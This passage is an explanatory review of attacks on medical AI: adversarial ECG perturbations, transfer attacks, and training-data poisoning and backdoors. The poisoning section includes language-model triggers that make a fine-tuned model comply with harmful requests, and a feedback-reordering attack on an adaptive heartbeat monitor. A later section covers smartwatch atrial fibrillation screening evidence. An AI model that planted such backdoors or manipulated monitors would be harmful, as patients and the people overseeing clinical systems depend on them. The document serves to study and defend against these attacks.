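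The attack targeted a neural network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. One waveform was meant to make any heartbeat look like a premature beat from the heart's upper chambers, and another like one from the lower chambers. When added to stored recordings, the waveforms succeeded 65.4% and 56.2% of the time, respectively. They were clearly visible, with limits of 19% and 40% of the heartbeat's full height.

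The success rate was much lower on a person. The researchers attached an electrode to the chest of a healthy volunteer and added the waveforms to the signal through a wire, before the target device digitized it. They ran ten two-minute trials with each waveform and made 40 attempts per trial. On average, about five extra beats per trial received the upper-chamber label and three received the lower-chamber label, or 12% and 8% of the attempts.

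Even the larger number is hard to interpret because, without any attack, the network wrongly gave the upper-chamber label to about 12 of the volunteer's 150 or so normal beats. The attack added fewer errors than that. The result for the lower chambers is clearer because the network assigned no lower-chamber labels in the recordings without an attack. Ono and colleagues suspect that electrical noise and imprecise scaling of the waveforms weakened the attack.

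The researchers also considered who could carry out the attack. Patients have access to their monitors but know little about the model, and insurers and pharmacies rarely handle the device. A manufacturer could build the extra circuit into its product. They concluded that the most plausible attacker was a hospital employee with access to both the device and confidential details of the model. A specialist who looked at the tracing would probably notice the noise, so the attack depends on no specialist reviewing it, or on the specialist being the attacker.

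### One perturbation for many patients

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many different recordings, so the attacker doesn't need to see a patient's recording first. Adversarial beats are universal perturbations for single heartbeats. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) tried to do the same for whole twelve-lead ECGs.

The SCAR paper argues that a universal perturbation can't be both effective and invisible on an ECG because heartbeats differ too much from person to person. Invisible attacks usually stay within about 10 microvolts. SCAR allows 100 microvolts on the limb leads and one chest lead, and 200 on the other five chest leads, but it requires the change to look like something a heart could produce. The perturbation must be smooth over about 50 milliseconds and contain only frequencies below 15 hertz. SCAR applies these rules at every step of the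 calculation.

For comparison, Jia and Liao gave an older universal attack the same height limits and filtered its perturbation only at the end. They calculated both attacks on a convolutional network, a common design for reading signals, using the public ECG collection PTB-XL. They then tested the attacks on networks with other designs and on two other collections.

| Target | Recordings misclassified with SCAR | With the older attack, filtered at the end |
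|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, PTB-XL | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| ResNet (a deeper design), PTB-XL | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| Hybrid with a transformer, PTB-XL | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.4% | 31.1% |

SCAR did far better than the older attack against the ResNet, where filtering at the end ruined the older attack. Elsewhere the two were within five percentage points of each other. Both lost more than half of their success on recordings from other collections, so calling either one "universal" overstates how well it transfers.

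Of the successful SCAR attacks, 90.2% made the network report a heart attack. Jia and Liao explain that the perturbation imitates a raised ST segment, which doctors treat as a sign of some heart attacks. The ST segment is the part of the tracing just after the main spike. If their explanation is right, SCAR is closer to forgery than to the invisible attack on the rhythm classifier. The network would be correctly detecting signs of a heart attack in the altered tracing, which might also mislead a cardiologist.

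That would make it more dangerous, but the evidence is weak. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but do not say how many cardiologists they asked or which recordings the cardiologists saw. They also do not describe how to align the perturbation with the heartbeats, which fall at different moments in different recordings. Without such alignment, it is hard to see how one fixed waveform could raise the ST segment in most recordings.

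### Attacking a model without a copy of it

Manufacturers rarely publish their models, so a real attacker would often lack the weights. The attacker could instead use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, calculating an adversarial example on it and submitting that example to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns.

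In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues tested adversarial examples on three classifiers they had built to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and skin cancer in close-up photographs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced the accuracy of all three to zero when it used the target's own weights. When it used a separately trained substitute, accuracy fell from 91% to 0.01% on retinas, from 95% to 15% on X-rays and from 88% to 38% on skin. The substitutes had the same design as their targets, which made the attack more effective. But an attacker could have guessed the design, because most successful medical image models at the time were adapted from a few public networks.

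SCAR's results on the ResNet and the hybrid show how much less effective an ECG attack can be when the target's design differs from that of the model used to calculate the attack. A preprint on wearable heart monitors, *Beyond Input Stability*, reports a stronger transfer attack. The target was a random forest, an older kind of model made of many decision trees. On test data from a public set of 87,906 heartbeats, the attack cut the model's sensitivity to abnormal beats from 96.2% to 45.3%. A random forest has no gradient that an attacker could use directly, but examples calculated on another model still misled it.

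The same preprint tested whether simple checks on a single signal could detect attacks that smooth the ECG's amplitude. The checks scored between 0.27 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Other black-box attackers use the model's output for each altered recording to adjust the next one. They need repeated access to the model, which a watch's owner or a hospital employee might have but a stranger usually would not. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, a paper from Marquette University, also describes an attack on a neural network for heart rhythms that was carried out without knowing the network's internal workings.

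### Why not simply replace the recording?

Anyone who can add a calculated perturbation to a recording could usually replace the whole recording instead, which requires no model or mathematics. A replacement from someone with atrial fibrillation would also convince a cardiologist, because it shows real atrial fibrillation. If replacement is always easier, adversarial examples are mostly of academic interest.

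Finlayson and colleagues answer that a replacement image may be recognizable as someone else's. Images of the retina, chest and skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same person under another name. A small perturbation to the patient's own image would preserve the identifying details and pass both checks. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues imagine fraudsters first submitting photographs of other patients' moles, then turning to perturbations when insurers start checking identity.

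This is a good answer for images, but for ECGs it depends on someone comparing each new tracing with the patient's old ones. Neither paper shows that insurers do this.

Human review offers only limited protection against adversarial examples. A reviewer who opens a subtly perturbed recording still sees the patient's own heartbeat and true rhythm, so she has no reason to suspect tampering. If her reading determines the diagnosis, she will overrule the model and the attack will fail. A perturbation is therefore most useful to an attacker when the model's output determines the diagnosis and people check only that the recording is genuine. It could also help in borderline cases, where experts disagree about the diagnosis and a reviewer has little basis for overruling the model.

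**Insurance payments.** Many people with a motive to mislead a model submit its data themselves, so they wouldn't need to break into anything. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion a year. Much of it is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. If insurers required a model's confirmation before paying for an operation, a dishonest doctor could perturb the image until the model gave it. The 2018 preprint cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Insurers might also cheat by altering mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified for surgery.

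In a drug trial, a company might perturb the wearable readings or scans taken after treatment so that its drug appeared to work. This would help the company only if regulators accepted a model's output as a measure of the drug's success. By 2019 the FDA had expressed interest in using such measures.

**Patients and their doctors.** Ono and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide an abnormal rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment. Finlayson and colleagues describe a doctor who is certain her patient needs an opioid but expects an insurer's risk model to refuse it. She could choose phrases or billing codes the model is known to accept.

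Some of this behavior is legal. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It advised billing for the syndrome's component diseases instead, and every code on such a claim can be true. A dermatologist can also choose any camera angle, and researchers have shown that rotating an image can be enough to fool a classifier.

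### The record of real attacks

No published evidence appears to confirm that anyone has attacked a clinical model in routine use with a calculated adversarial example. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that such attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", and the Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard noted that adversarial examples had not made a significant impact in any field outside the laboratory. Those statements are now seven years old, but the later ECG studies by Ono and colleagues and by Jia and Liao report their own experiments and cite no confirmed case.

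One plausible reason for this is that ordinary fraud still works, so criminals don't need anything more sophisticated. Another is that a successful attack would be hard to discover, because the recording would look genuine and an investigator would need an untouched copy to prove that anyone had changed it.

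## Corrupted training data and feedback

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, so the error becomes part of the model and reaches every hospital that installs it. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes one recording but not the model.

### How poisoning works

An attacker first needs a way to write to the training data. Hospital models learn from records, scans and recordings that many employees routinely enter. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add false examples without breaking into any system. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers also tune them using people's ratings of their answers, so a dishonest rater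 can poison a model too.

The attacker then adds examples with wrong answers, such as recordings of AF labeled "normal". In training, a false label counts as much as a true one. What the model learns depends on where the attacker puts the false labels:

- If they are spread at random, the model becomes less accurate for everyone.
- If they are all on one group of patients, such as women over 80, the model learns to miss AF in that group and works normally for everyone else.
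- If they are all on recordings that contain a particular mark, such as a tiny blip at a fixed position, the model learns to answer "normal" whenever the mark is present. This hidden behavior is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

Ordinary testing is likely to catch only the first kind. Suppose a model labels 95% of 10,000 test recordings correctly, and 40 of the recordings come from women over 80 with AF. If poisoning makes the model miss AF in 20 of those 40 that it would otherwise have caught, its accuracy falls to 94.8%, a drop that could pass for random variation. A backdoor doesn't lower the accuracy unless a test recording contains the trigger. And if the developer takes the test recordings from the same corrupted source, some of the model's errors will count as correct answers.

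Abtahi and colleagues add that an error against one group can resemble the health disparities hospitals already know about. Staff who noticed it might blame biased data and never look for an attacker.

### How many false examples an attacker needs

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model. The attacks typically worked on at least 60% of the inputs that contained the attacker's trigger. The researchers argue that success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data, so a larger dataset gives no protection. On this view, 250 false images would be as dangerous in a dataset of one million (0.025%) as in one of 10,000.

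They attribute this to repetition. Training usually runs through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples expose the model to the false pattern 750 to 1,250 times. But the clean samples repeat just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why the number of clean samples makes no difference. A more likely reason is that clean data rarely contradict a backdoor. If the trigger appears only in the poisoned samples, the model learns nothing about it from additional clean ones.

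The most direct evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

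The backdoor worked about equally well at all four model sizes with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They raised every model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output was, by more than 200. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. There, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

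These experiments are weaker evidence about medicine than Abtahi and colleagues suggest. Gibberish is easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior, such as subtly wrong drug advice, would take more samples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

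The other experiments in the review support the claim about numbers less strongly. Abtahi and colleagues list a medical use beside each one, but most of the experiments used general text or standard image collections, and only some included medical images. Souly and colleagues describe two of them. In one, 100 poisoned samples were enough to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. In the other, the attackers poisoned the human ratings used to tune a model. Souly and colleagues say that no earlier study of poisoning at these later stages of training had tested the effect of changing the mix of clean and poisoned data.

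There is also less reason to expect the rule to hold for an error against one patient group. The clean data would contain many correctly labeled patients from that group, and each would push the model back toward the right answer, so the share of false labels within the group probably matters.

### Eight imagined attacks on hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues used this evidence to construct eight attack scenarios. All are hypothetical, and none describes a documented incident.

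| Target | What the attacker corrupts | False examples | Estimated time to detection | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Images in a hospital archive | 250–300 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises doctors | Ratings of its answers | 100–200 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | Not given | 3–6 months | Medium |
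| Cancer classifier shared by several hospitals | One hospital's contribution | Not given | Over a year | Medium |
| Software that writes up visits | The visits themselves, using fake patients | 200–500 people | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Records of past transplants | 500–1,000 | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Records of past crises | 300–500 | Over a year | Low |
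| Commercial model sold to many hospitals | The vendor's training data | 1,000–2,000 | Over a year | Medium |

The detection times are the researchers' judgments. "Medium" confidence means that similar studies exist in related fields, and "low" means that they extrapolated with significant uncertainty. They gave no scenario "high" confidence. None of the eight targets is a watch or a bedside monitor, but a model that detects AF could learn from poisoned recordings in the same way.

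In the fake-patient scenario, attackers recruit 200 to 500 people, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000, to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software writes up the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. To detect the scheme, the hospital would have to compare visits across patients, which many hospitals avoid for fear of breaking privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that US and European law allow such checks under certain conditions, so the obstacle is mostly practical.

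The scheme is unlikely to work. One of the scripted phrases is "probably just stress", which many real patients say. The model would also learn from their records what tends to follow the phrase, and those records would far outnumber the fake ones.

An attack on a vendor could do more damage. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned commercial model could reach 50 to 200 institutions. Free models spread widely too. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on shared pretrained models. A backdoor would still have to survive each hospital's fine-tuning.

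Someone inside the vendor might be able to corrupt a model by editing its weights, without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers edited 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. They checked the edits on a set of 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

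### False medical articles in a language model's training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested poisoning with medical content on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles. In altered copies of The Pile, these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

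The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or word fragments), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann does not make clear whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, but the effect is modest either way. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at this level of misinformation contained incorrect information, but gives no matching figure for an unpoisoned model, so it's unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

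The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Few of a benchmark's fixed questions are likely to concern any particular false claim. Careful prompting and further tuning didn't repair the models.

The researchers estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, which almost any attacker could afford. The estimate assumes that success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, which it keeps at 0.001%. If only the number of poisoned articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. The share is probably the better guide for false facts, because a larger collection also contains more true statements about vaccines.

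Getting the articles into the training data is the harder part. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical center, an attacker could hide them in a web page's invisible code and time this to coincide with a scheduled crawl, when software collects pages for training. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says that having experts check the collected data is impractical and prohibitively expensive at such a scale.

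Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output instead. Their software picks out medical terms and phrases and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, which means the software missed about 8% of the harmful content and about one in five of its warnings was false. Harmful answers are probably rarer in everyday use than in the test, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

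The same check could also catch ordinary errors, which may be more common than deliberate poisoning. The web was full of medical misinformation before model poisoning existed, and even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that look up those documents while they work.

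### Training together without sharing records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their patients' records. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and sends out the new version. This repeats for many rounds.

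In federated learning, the records never leave the hospital, so nobody else can check them for false labels. The server receives only numerical model updates, which vary even among honest hospitals because their patients differ. Some systems also restrict access to individual updates. A dishonest hospital could poison a pooled dataset too, but investigators could later examine its records. If a federated model starts to miss a rare cancer, the averaged weights don't show whose update was responsible.

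A malicious hospital can also alter its update directly, without using false records. In an equal average of 50 hospitals, each has 2% of the influence, so an attacker might exaggerate its update to outweigh the others. Servers can use averaging methods that limit the influence of unusual updates, but Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded such methods by keeping their updates within the normal range.

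They also report that one malicious participant with 250 poisoned samples had a success rate of at least 60% in a simulated federation. They cite a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues for this, but Souly and colleagues describe that paper as an attack on the fine-tuning of a single language model and mention no federation, so the figure needs confirmation.

### Monitors that keep adjusting in use

Some monitors keep learning from feedback after a hospital installs them so that they can adapt to changes in patients and equipment. This gives attackers another way to manipulate them.

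One such method builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that omits the correct one at a chosen long-run rate. Suppose a classifier gives a heartbeat an 88% probability of being normal and a 9% probability of being ventricular, an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. An ordinary monitor reports "normal", but a conformal monitor might report "normal or ventricular", so a clinician can see that the beat is worth checking.

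Vashagh and Vashagh (2026), in *ConformalShift*, studied a version with a separate threshold for each class of heartbeat. The set includes class c if

1 − p_c ≤ q_c

where p_c is the classifier's probability for the class and q_c is the threshold. A higher threshold lets in less likely classes. In the adaptive version, the threshold moves as doctors' verified diagnoses arrive:

new q_c = q₀ + ρ(old q_c − q₀) + η Σ(eᵢ − α)

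- q₀ is the starting threshold, 0.92 in the experiments, and ρ (rho), 0.995, pulls the threshold slightly back toward it at each step.
- The sum Σ covers the newly verified heartbeats that really belonged to class c.
- eᵢ is 1 if the set for heartbeat i left out the true class (a miss) and 0 if it included it.
- α (alpha) is the intended miss rate, 0.1, and η (eta), 0.08, controls the size of the adjustment.

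The monitor also keeps each threshold between fixed limits. A miss raises the threshold by 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, and a correct set lowers it by 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. One miss therefore offsets nine correct sets, which keeps the miss rate near one in ten.

Feedback arrives late, so the threshold at any moment depends on which diagnoses have come in. The ConformalShift attacker changes the order in which earlier heartbeats reach the monitor, but leaves every signal, diagnosis and classifier output genuine. Feedback on each heartbeat follows after a fixed delay. If feedback on correct sets arrives before the target heartbeat and feedback on a miss arrives after it, the ventricular threshold will be low when the monitor assesses the target.

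In one example, the classifier gave a ventricular beat a probability of about 9.4%. With the heartbeats in their original order, the threshold was 0.9592, which admits any class with a probability of at least 4.1%, so the set included "ventricular". Reordering the heartbeats lowered the threshold to 0.8804, which raised the minimum probability to 12% and excluded "ventricular".

Vashagh and Vashagh tested the attack on two public ECG collections, MIT-BIH and INCART, with two classifiers built from decision trees, Extra Trees and HistGradientBoosting. Without an attack, the conformal sets recovered 63% to 77% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers had missed. The attack targeted these recovered beats. It could move each of the 24 heartbeats before the target by up to eight places for Extra Trees, and each of the 16 before it by up to four places for HistGradientBoosting.

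| Recordings | Classifier | Beats hidden by the attack | Average for random reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
| MIT-BIH | HistGradientBoosting | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| INCART | HistGradientBoosting | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |

The researchers did not use the MIT-BIH recordings in the table to choose the attack's settings, and they did not adjust the settings for INCART. The attack clearly did better than chance, but its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 90% for four of six beats. When the researchers halved the permitted movement for Extra Trees to four places, the attack hid only one of the same six beats.

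The experiment greatly favored the attacker, who had full knowledge of the classifier and the update rule and knew which beat to target before it reached the monitor. The monitor also received a verified diagnosis for every heartbeat, with a delay of only two or four beats. No doctor works that fast, and a hospital that had such diagnoses would have little need for the monitor. Realistic feedback might cover only a few beats and arrive hours later, which might give an attacker more time to rearrange messages but far fewer messages to rearrange.

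## What an alert is worth, and how monitoring tools are validated

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert depends only on the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the condition, which is the share of people tested who have it.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the share of people who have the condition and get an alert. The bottom is that share plus the share of people who get an alert without having the condition.

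Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch that detects atrial fibrillation (AF) with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 1% of them have AF, the watch flags 95 of those 100 people. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 people. Just over half of the alerts (99 of 194) are therefore false, even though the watch classifies about 99% of wearers correctly.

| Prevalence | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
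|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 99% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

An alert from the same watch is far more likely to be correct in a group where 10% have AF, such as patients at a heart clinic. The last row shows what happens if a fault or an attack cuts specificity to 95%. The watch still finds 95 of the 100 people with AF, because its sensitivity hasn't changed, but five out of six alerts are now false. An attacker could therefore lead doctors to ignore a monitor by causing false alerts, without hiding any true ones.

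Real devices can do worse than the last row. The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* (2026) list a handheld ECG recorder, the Zenicor, whose software had 98% sensitivity and 88% specificity but a PPV of only 2.8%. These figures imply that only about one in 300 of the cases it assessed was AF. The device can still be useful because a doctor can look at the flagged tracing and reject a false alert within minutes, whereas a PPG alert comes without an ECG to check.

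The lack of an alert is also less reassuring in groups where the condition is more common. In Apple's 2025 validation study of its high blood pressure notification, sensitivity was 41% and specificity was about 92%. In a group where 15% have undiagnosed hypertension, an alert would raise a wearer's probability of having it to 47%, and no alert would lower it to 10%. In a group where 45% have it, an alert would raise the probability to 81%, and no alert would lower it only to 34%.

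### Why accuracy falls outside the study

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a tool is used on new patients, but they often change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

*Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that detected AF from Apple Watch data. In patients undergoing cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal rhythm, it had 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In outpatients who reported having AF, both figures were about 68%. At a prevalence of 1%, this difference would reduce the positive predictive value (PPV) from 9% to 2%. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the labels, because a person who reports having AF may have a normal rhythm for much of the day. Cardioversion patients are also easy to classify, because they lie still under supervision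 and their AF usually lasts until the procedure.

Researchers often test watches on groups in which atrial fibrillation (AF) is far more common than in the general population. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, pooled 26 studies in which 11% of participants had AF. A positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) from such a group would be much too high for ordinary wearers.

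Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers count recordings that the software can't classify. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* reports that the Apple Watch's ECG feature achieved 98.5% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity in internal validation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* reviews an independent study of patients awaiting cardioversion, which found 94.6% sensitivity and 100% specificity when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording. These figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4% when the researchers counted unclassifiable or poor recordings as errors. The software couldn't classify 27.9% of the first recordings, but doctors who read the tracings themselves failed to classify only 1.6%. Either method of counting is defensible, but the higher figures apply to patients who repeat inconclusive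 recordings and the lower ones to patients who record only once.

A change of hardware can also cause a shift. According to menow.fr's *Apple Watch et Galaxy Watch*, researchers used both watches to record ECGs from 2,211 South Korean patients, then ran the recordings through the same experimental software to detect weak contraction of the heart's main pumping chamber, with ultrasound as the reference. At the same threshold, 200 patients (9%) tested positive with one watch and negative with the other. A developer who validates a model on one brand can't assume the result holds for another.

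The researchers also had 108 people record at home, of whom 38 had the condition. Requiring positive results on several days reduced false alerts from 18 to 9 and cases found from 33 to 31, raising the PPV from 65% to 78%. The participants were patients referred for an ultrasound, so the prevalence was high, at 35%. In a population where 1% had the condition, the several-day rule would have a PPV of about 6% with the same sensitivity and specificity. These results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract.

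### Studies and trials of smartwatch screening

The Apple Heart Study of 2019 showed that a watch could screen very large numbers of people, but its positive predictive value came from a small part of the sample. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 2,161 people received a notification and only 450 (about one in five) returned an ECG patch with usable data. Those who returned one may have differed from those who didn't. The study also shows why watches wait for several irregular readings before notifying the user. A single irregular stretch of pulse data matched atrial fibrillation on the patch 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a full notification.

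A similar study of Huawei devices enrolled 187,912 people and notified 0.23% of them, with a PPV of 91.6%, according to *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*. Participants were on average about 35 years old in the Huawei study and 41 in Apple's, but AF mostly affects older people. Neither study had a comparison group, so neither could show whether the watches found AF that doctors would otherwise have missed.

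To test whether screening helps patients, researchers have to assign people at random to screening or usual care. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* calls the 2022 eBRAVE-AF trial, in which people used a smartphone camera to record a photoplethysmogram (PPG), the first randomized trial to demonstrate a clinical benefit of digital screening for atrial fibrillation (AF). Screening produced more diagnoses that led to treatment, but the trial did not establish that it prevented strokes.

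The EQUAL trial tested a watch with both PPG and ECG functions in older people at high risk of stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results for 437 patients (median age 75) from two Dutch hospitals. Half received an Apple Watch for six months and half standard care. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes the procedure. Patients in the watch group wore it at least 12 hours a day and recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or the watch notified them of an irregular pulse. Two cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and discussed suspected arrhythmias with a cardiologist.

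Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 patients (9.6%) in the watch group and 5 (2.3%) in the comparison group. That is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened, though the confidence interval runs from about 9 to 34. Twelve of the 21 watch patients had no symptoms, while all five in the comparison group had symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). In 19 of the 21, the AF came and went.

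Only 20 of the 37 patients in EQUAL with at least one watch ECG initially labeled atrial fibrillation (AF) turned out to have it, a positive predictive value of 54%. The Apple Heart Study reported 84%, even though AF was far less common among its participants. But Apple's figure covers single notifications, while EQUAL's counts every person who received a false label at any point in six months. The median EQUAL patient sent in 21 recordings, and each was another chance for an error. The 17 patients with false labels were about 9% of those without AF, and they had nurses and cardiologists to catch the errors, which someone who buys a watch in a shop does not.

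Watches may be more useful for people who already have a diagnosis, because the prevalence is high and a clinic is expecting the data. Researchers at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London studied patients after ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue responsible for AF. One group recorded a daily ECG on an Apple Watch for a clinical team to review, and the other had ordinary follow-up. Letem světem Applem's *Apple Watch znovu překvapují. Po srdečním zákroku mohou pacientům ušetřit hospitalizaci* (2026) reports that the team found recurrent AF in 52.9% of the watch group and 34.9% of the ordinary follow-up group, after a median of 116 and 132 days respectively. The watch group also had fewer unplanned hospital admissions, while repeat ablations were about equally common in both groups. Quick remote answers may have kept worried patients out of hospital, in which case the benefit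 came from the clinical team as much as from the software.

A smartwatch can miss short episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF). *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a pilot study in patients with a recent stroke who already had an implanted heart monitor. The researchers could check the wearables against the implant's continuous record. Sensitivity depended mainly on how long the AF lasted and how long patients wore the device, and it was better when the device needed charging less often. The two wearables, an Apple Watch and a PulseOn device, did not differ significantly. A single sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the episodes and the hours of wear.

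### Whether finding AF earlier prevents strokes

No trial has yet shown that smartwatch screening prevents strokes or deaths. EQUAL was too small to show whether it does, with only two major cardiovascular events in each group. These were a stroke and a cardiovascular death with the watch, and two heart attacks without it. HealthDay's *Smartwatch-Based Screening Improves Detection of New-Onset A-Fib* (2026) quotes Michiel Winter, the senior investigator, as saying the findings suggest a potential reduction in stroke risk. EQUAL didn't test this, but it is a reasonable hope, since anticoagulants prevent strokes in many people with AF and every patient diagnosed in the trial began taking one. Apple lent the watches and paid for two of the investigators to travel to a conference.

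Trials with other devices were large enough to look for an effect on strokes. In the table, a hazard ratio or rate ratio below 1 favors screening.

| Trial | Screening tool | AF diagnosed, screening vs. usual care | Effect on outcomes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | Handheld ECG, used intermittently | More with screening | Combined outcome including stroke and death: 0.96 (0.92–1.00) |
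| LOOP | Implanted monitor | 31.8% vs. 12.2% | Stroke or other arterial clot: 0.80 (0.61–1.05) |
| AMALFI | 14-day ECG patch | 6.8% vs. 5.4% | Stroke: 1.08 (0.76–1.53) |
| EQUAL | Apple Watch for six months | 9.6% vs. 2.3% | Too few events |

STROKESTOP invited Swedish people aged 75 or 76 to screening for atrial fibrillation. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) calls the reduction in combined outcomes modest and notes that serious bleeding did not differ significantly between the groups. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation*). Because it combines several outcomes, it is weak evidence about strokes alone.

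The LOOP trial is the most awkward result for advocates of screening. *Implantable Loop Recorder Detection of Atrial Fibrillation to Prevent Stroke* (Svendsen and colleagues, 2021) reported that continuous monitoring found well over twice as much AF as usual care, but the fall in strokes could have been due to chance. One explanation is that brief, symptomless AF carries less risk than the AF doctors find without screening. In AMALFI, more than half of the patients whose AF the patch detected were in AF less than 10% of the time, according to MedPath's *Remote ECG Patch Screening Shows Modest Increase in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*. If short episodes are less dangerous, a more sensitive watch will find more people who would benefit less from an anticoagulant but face the usual risk of bleeding.

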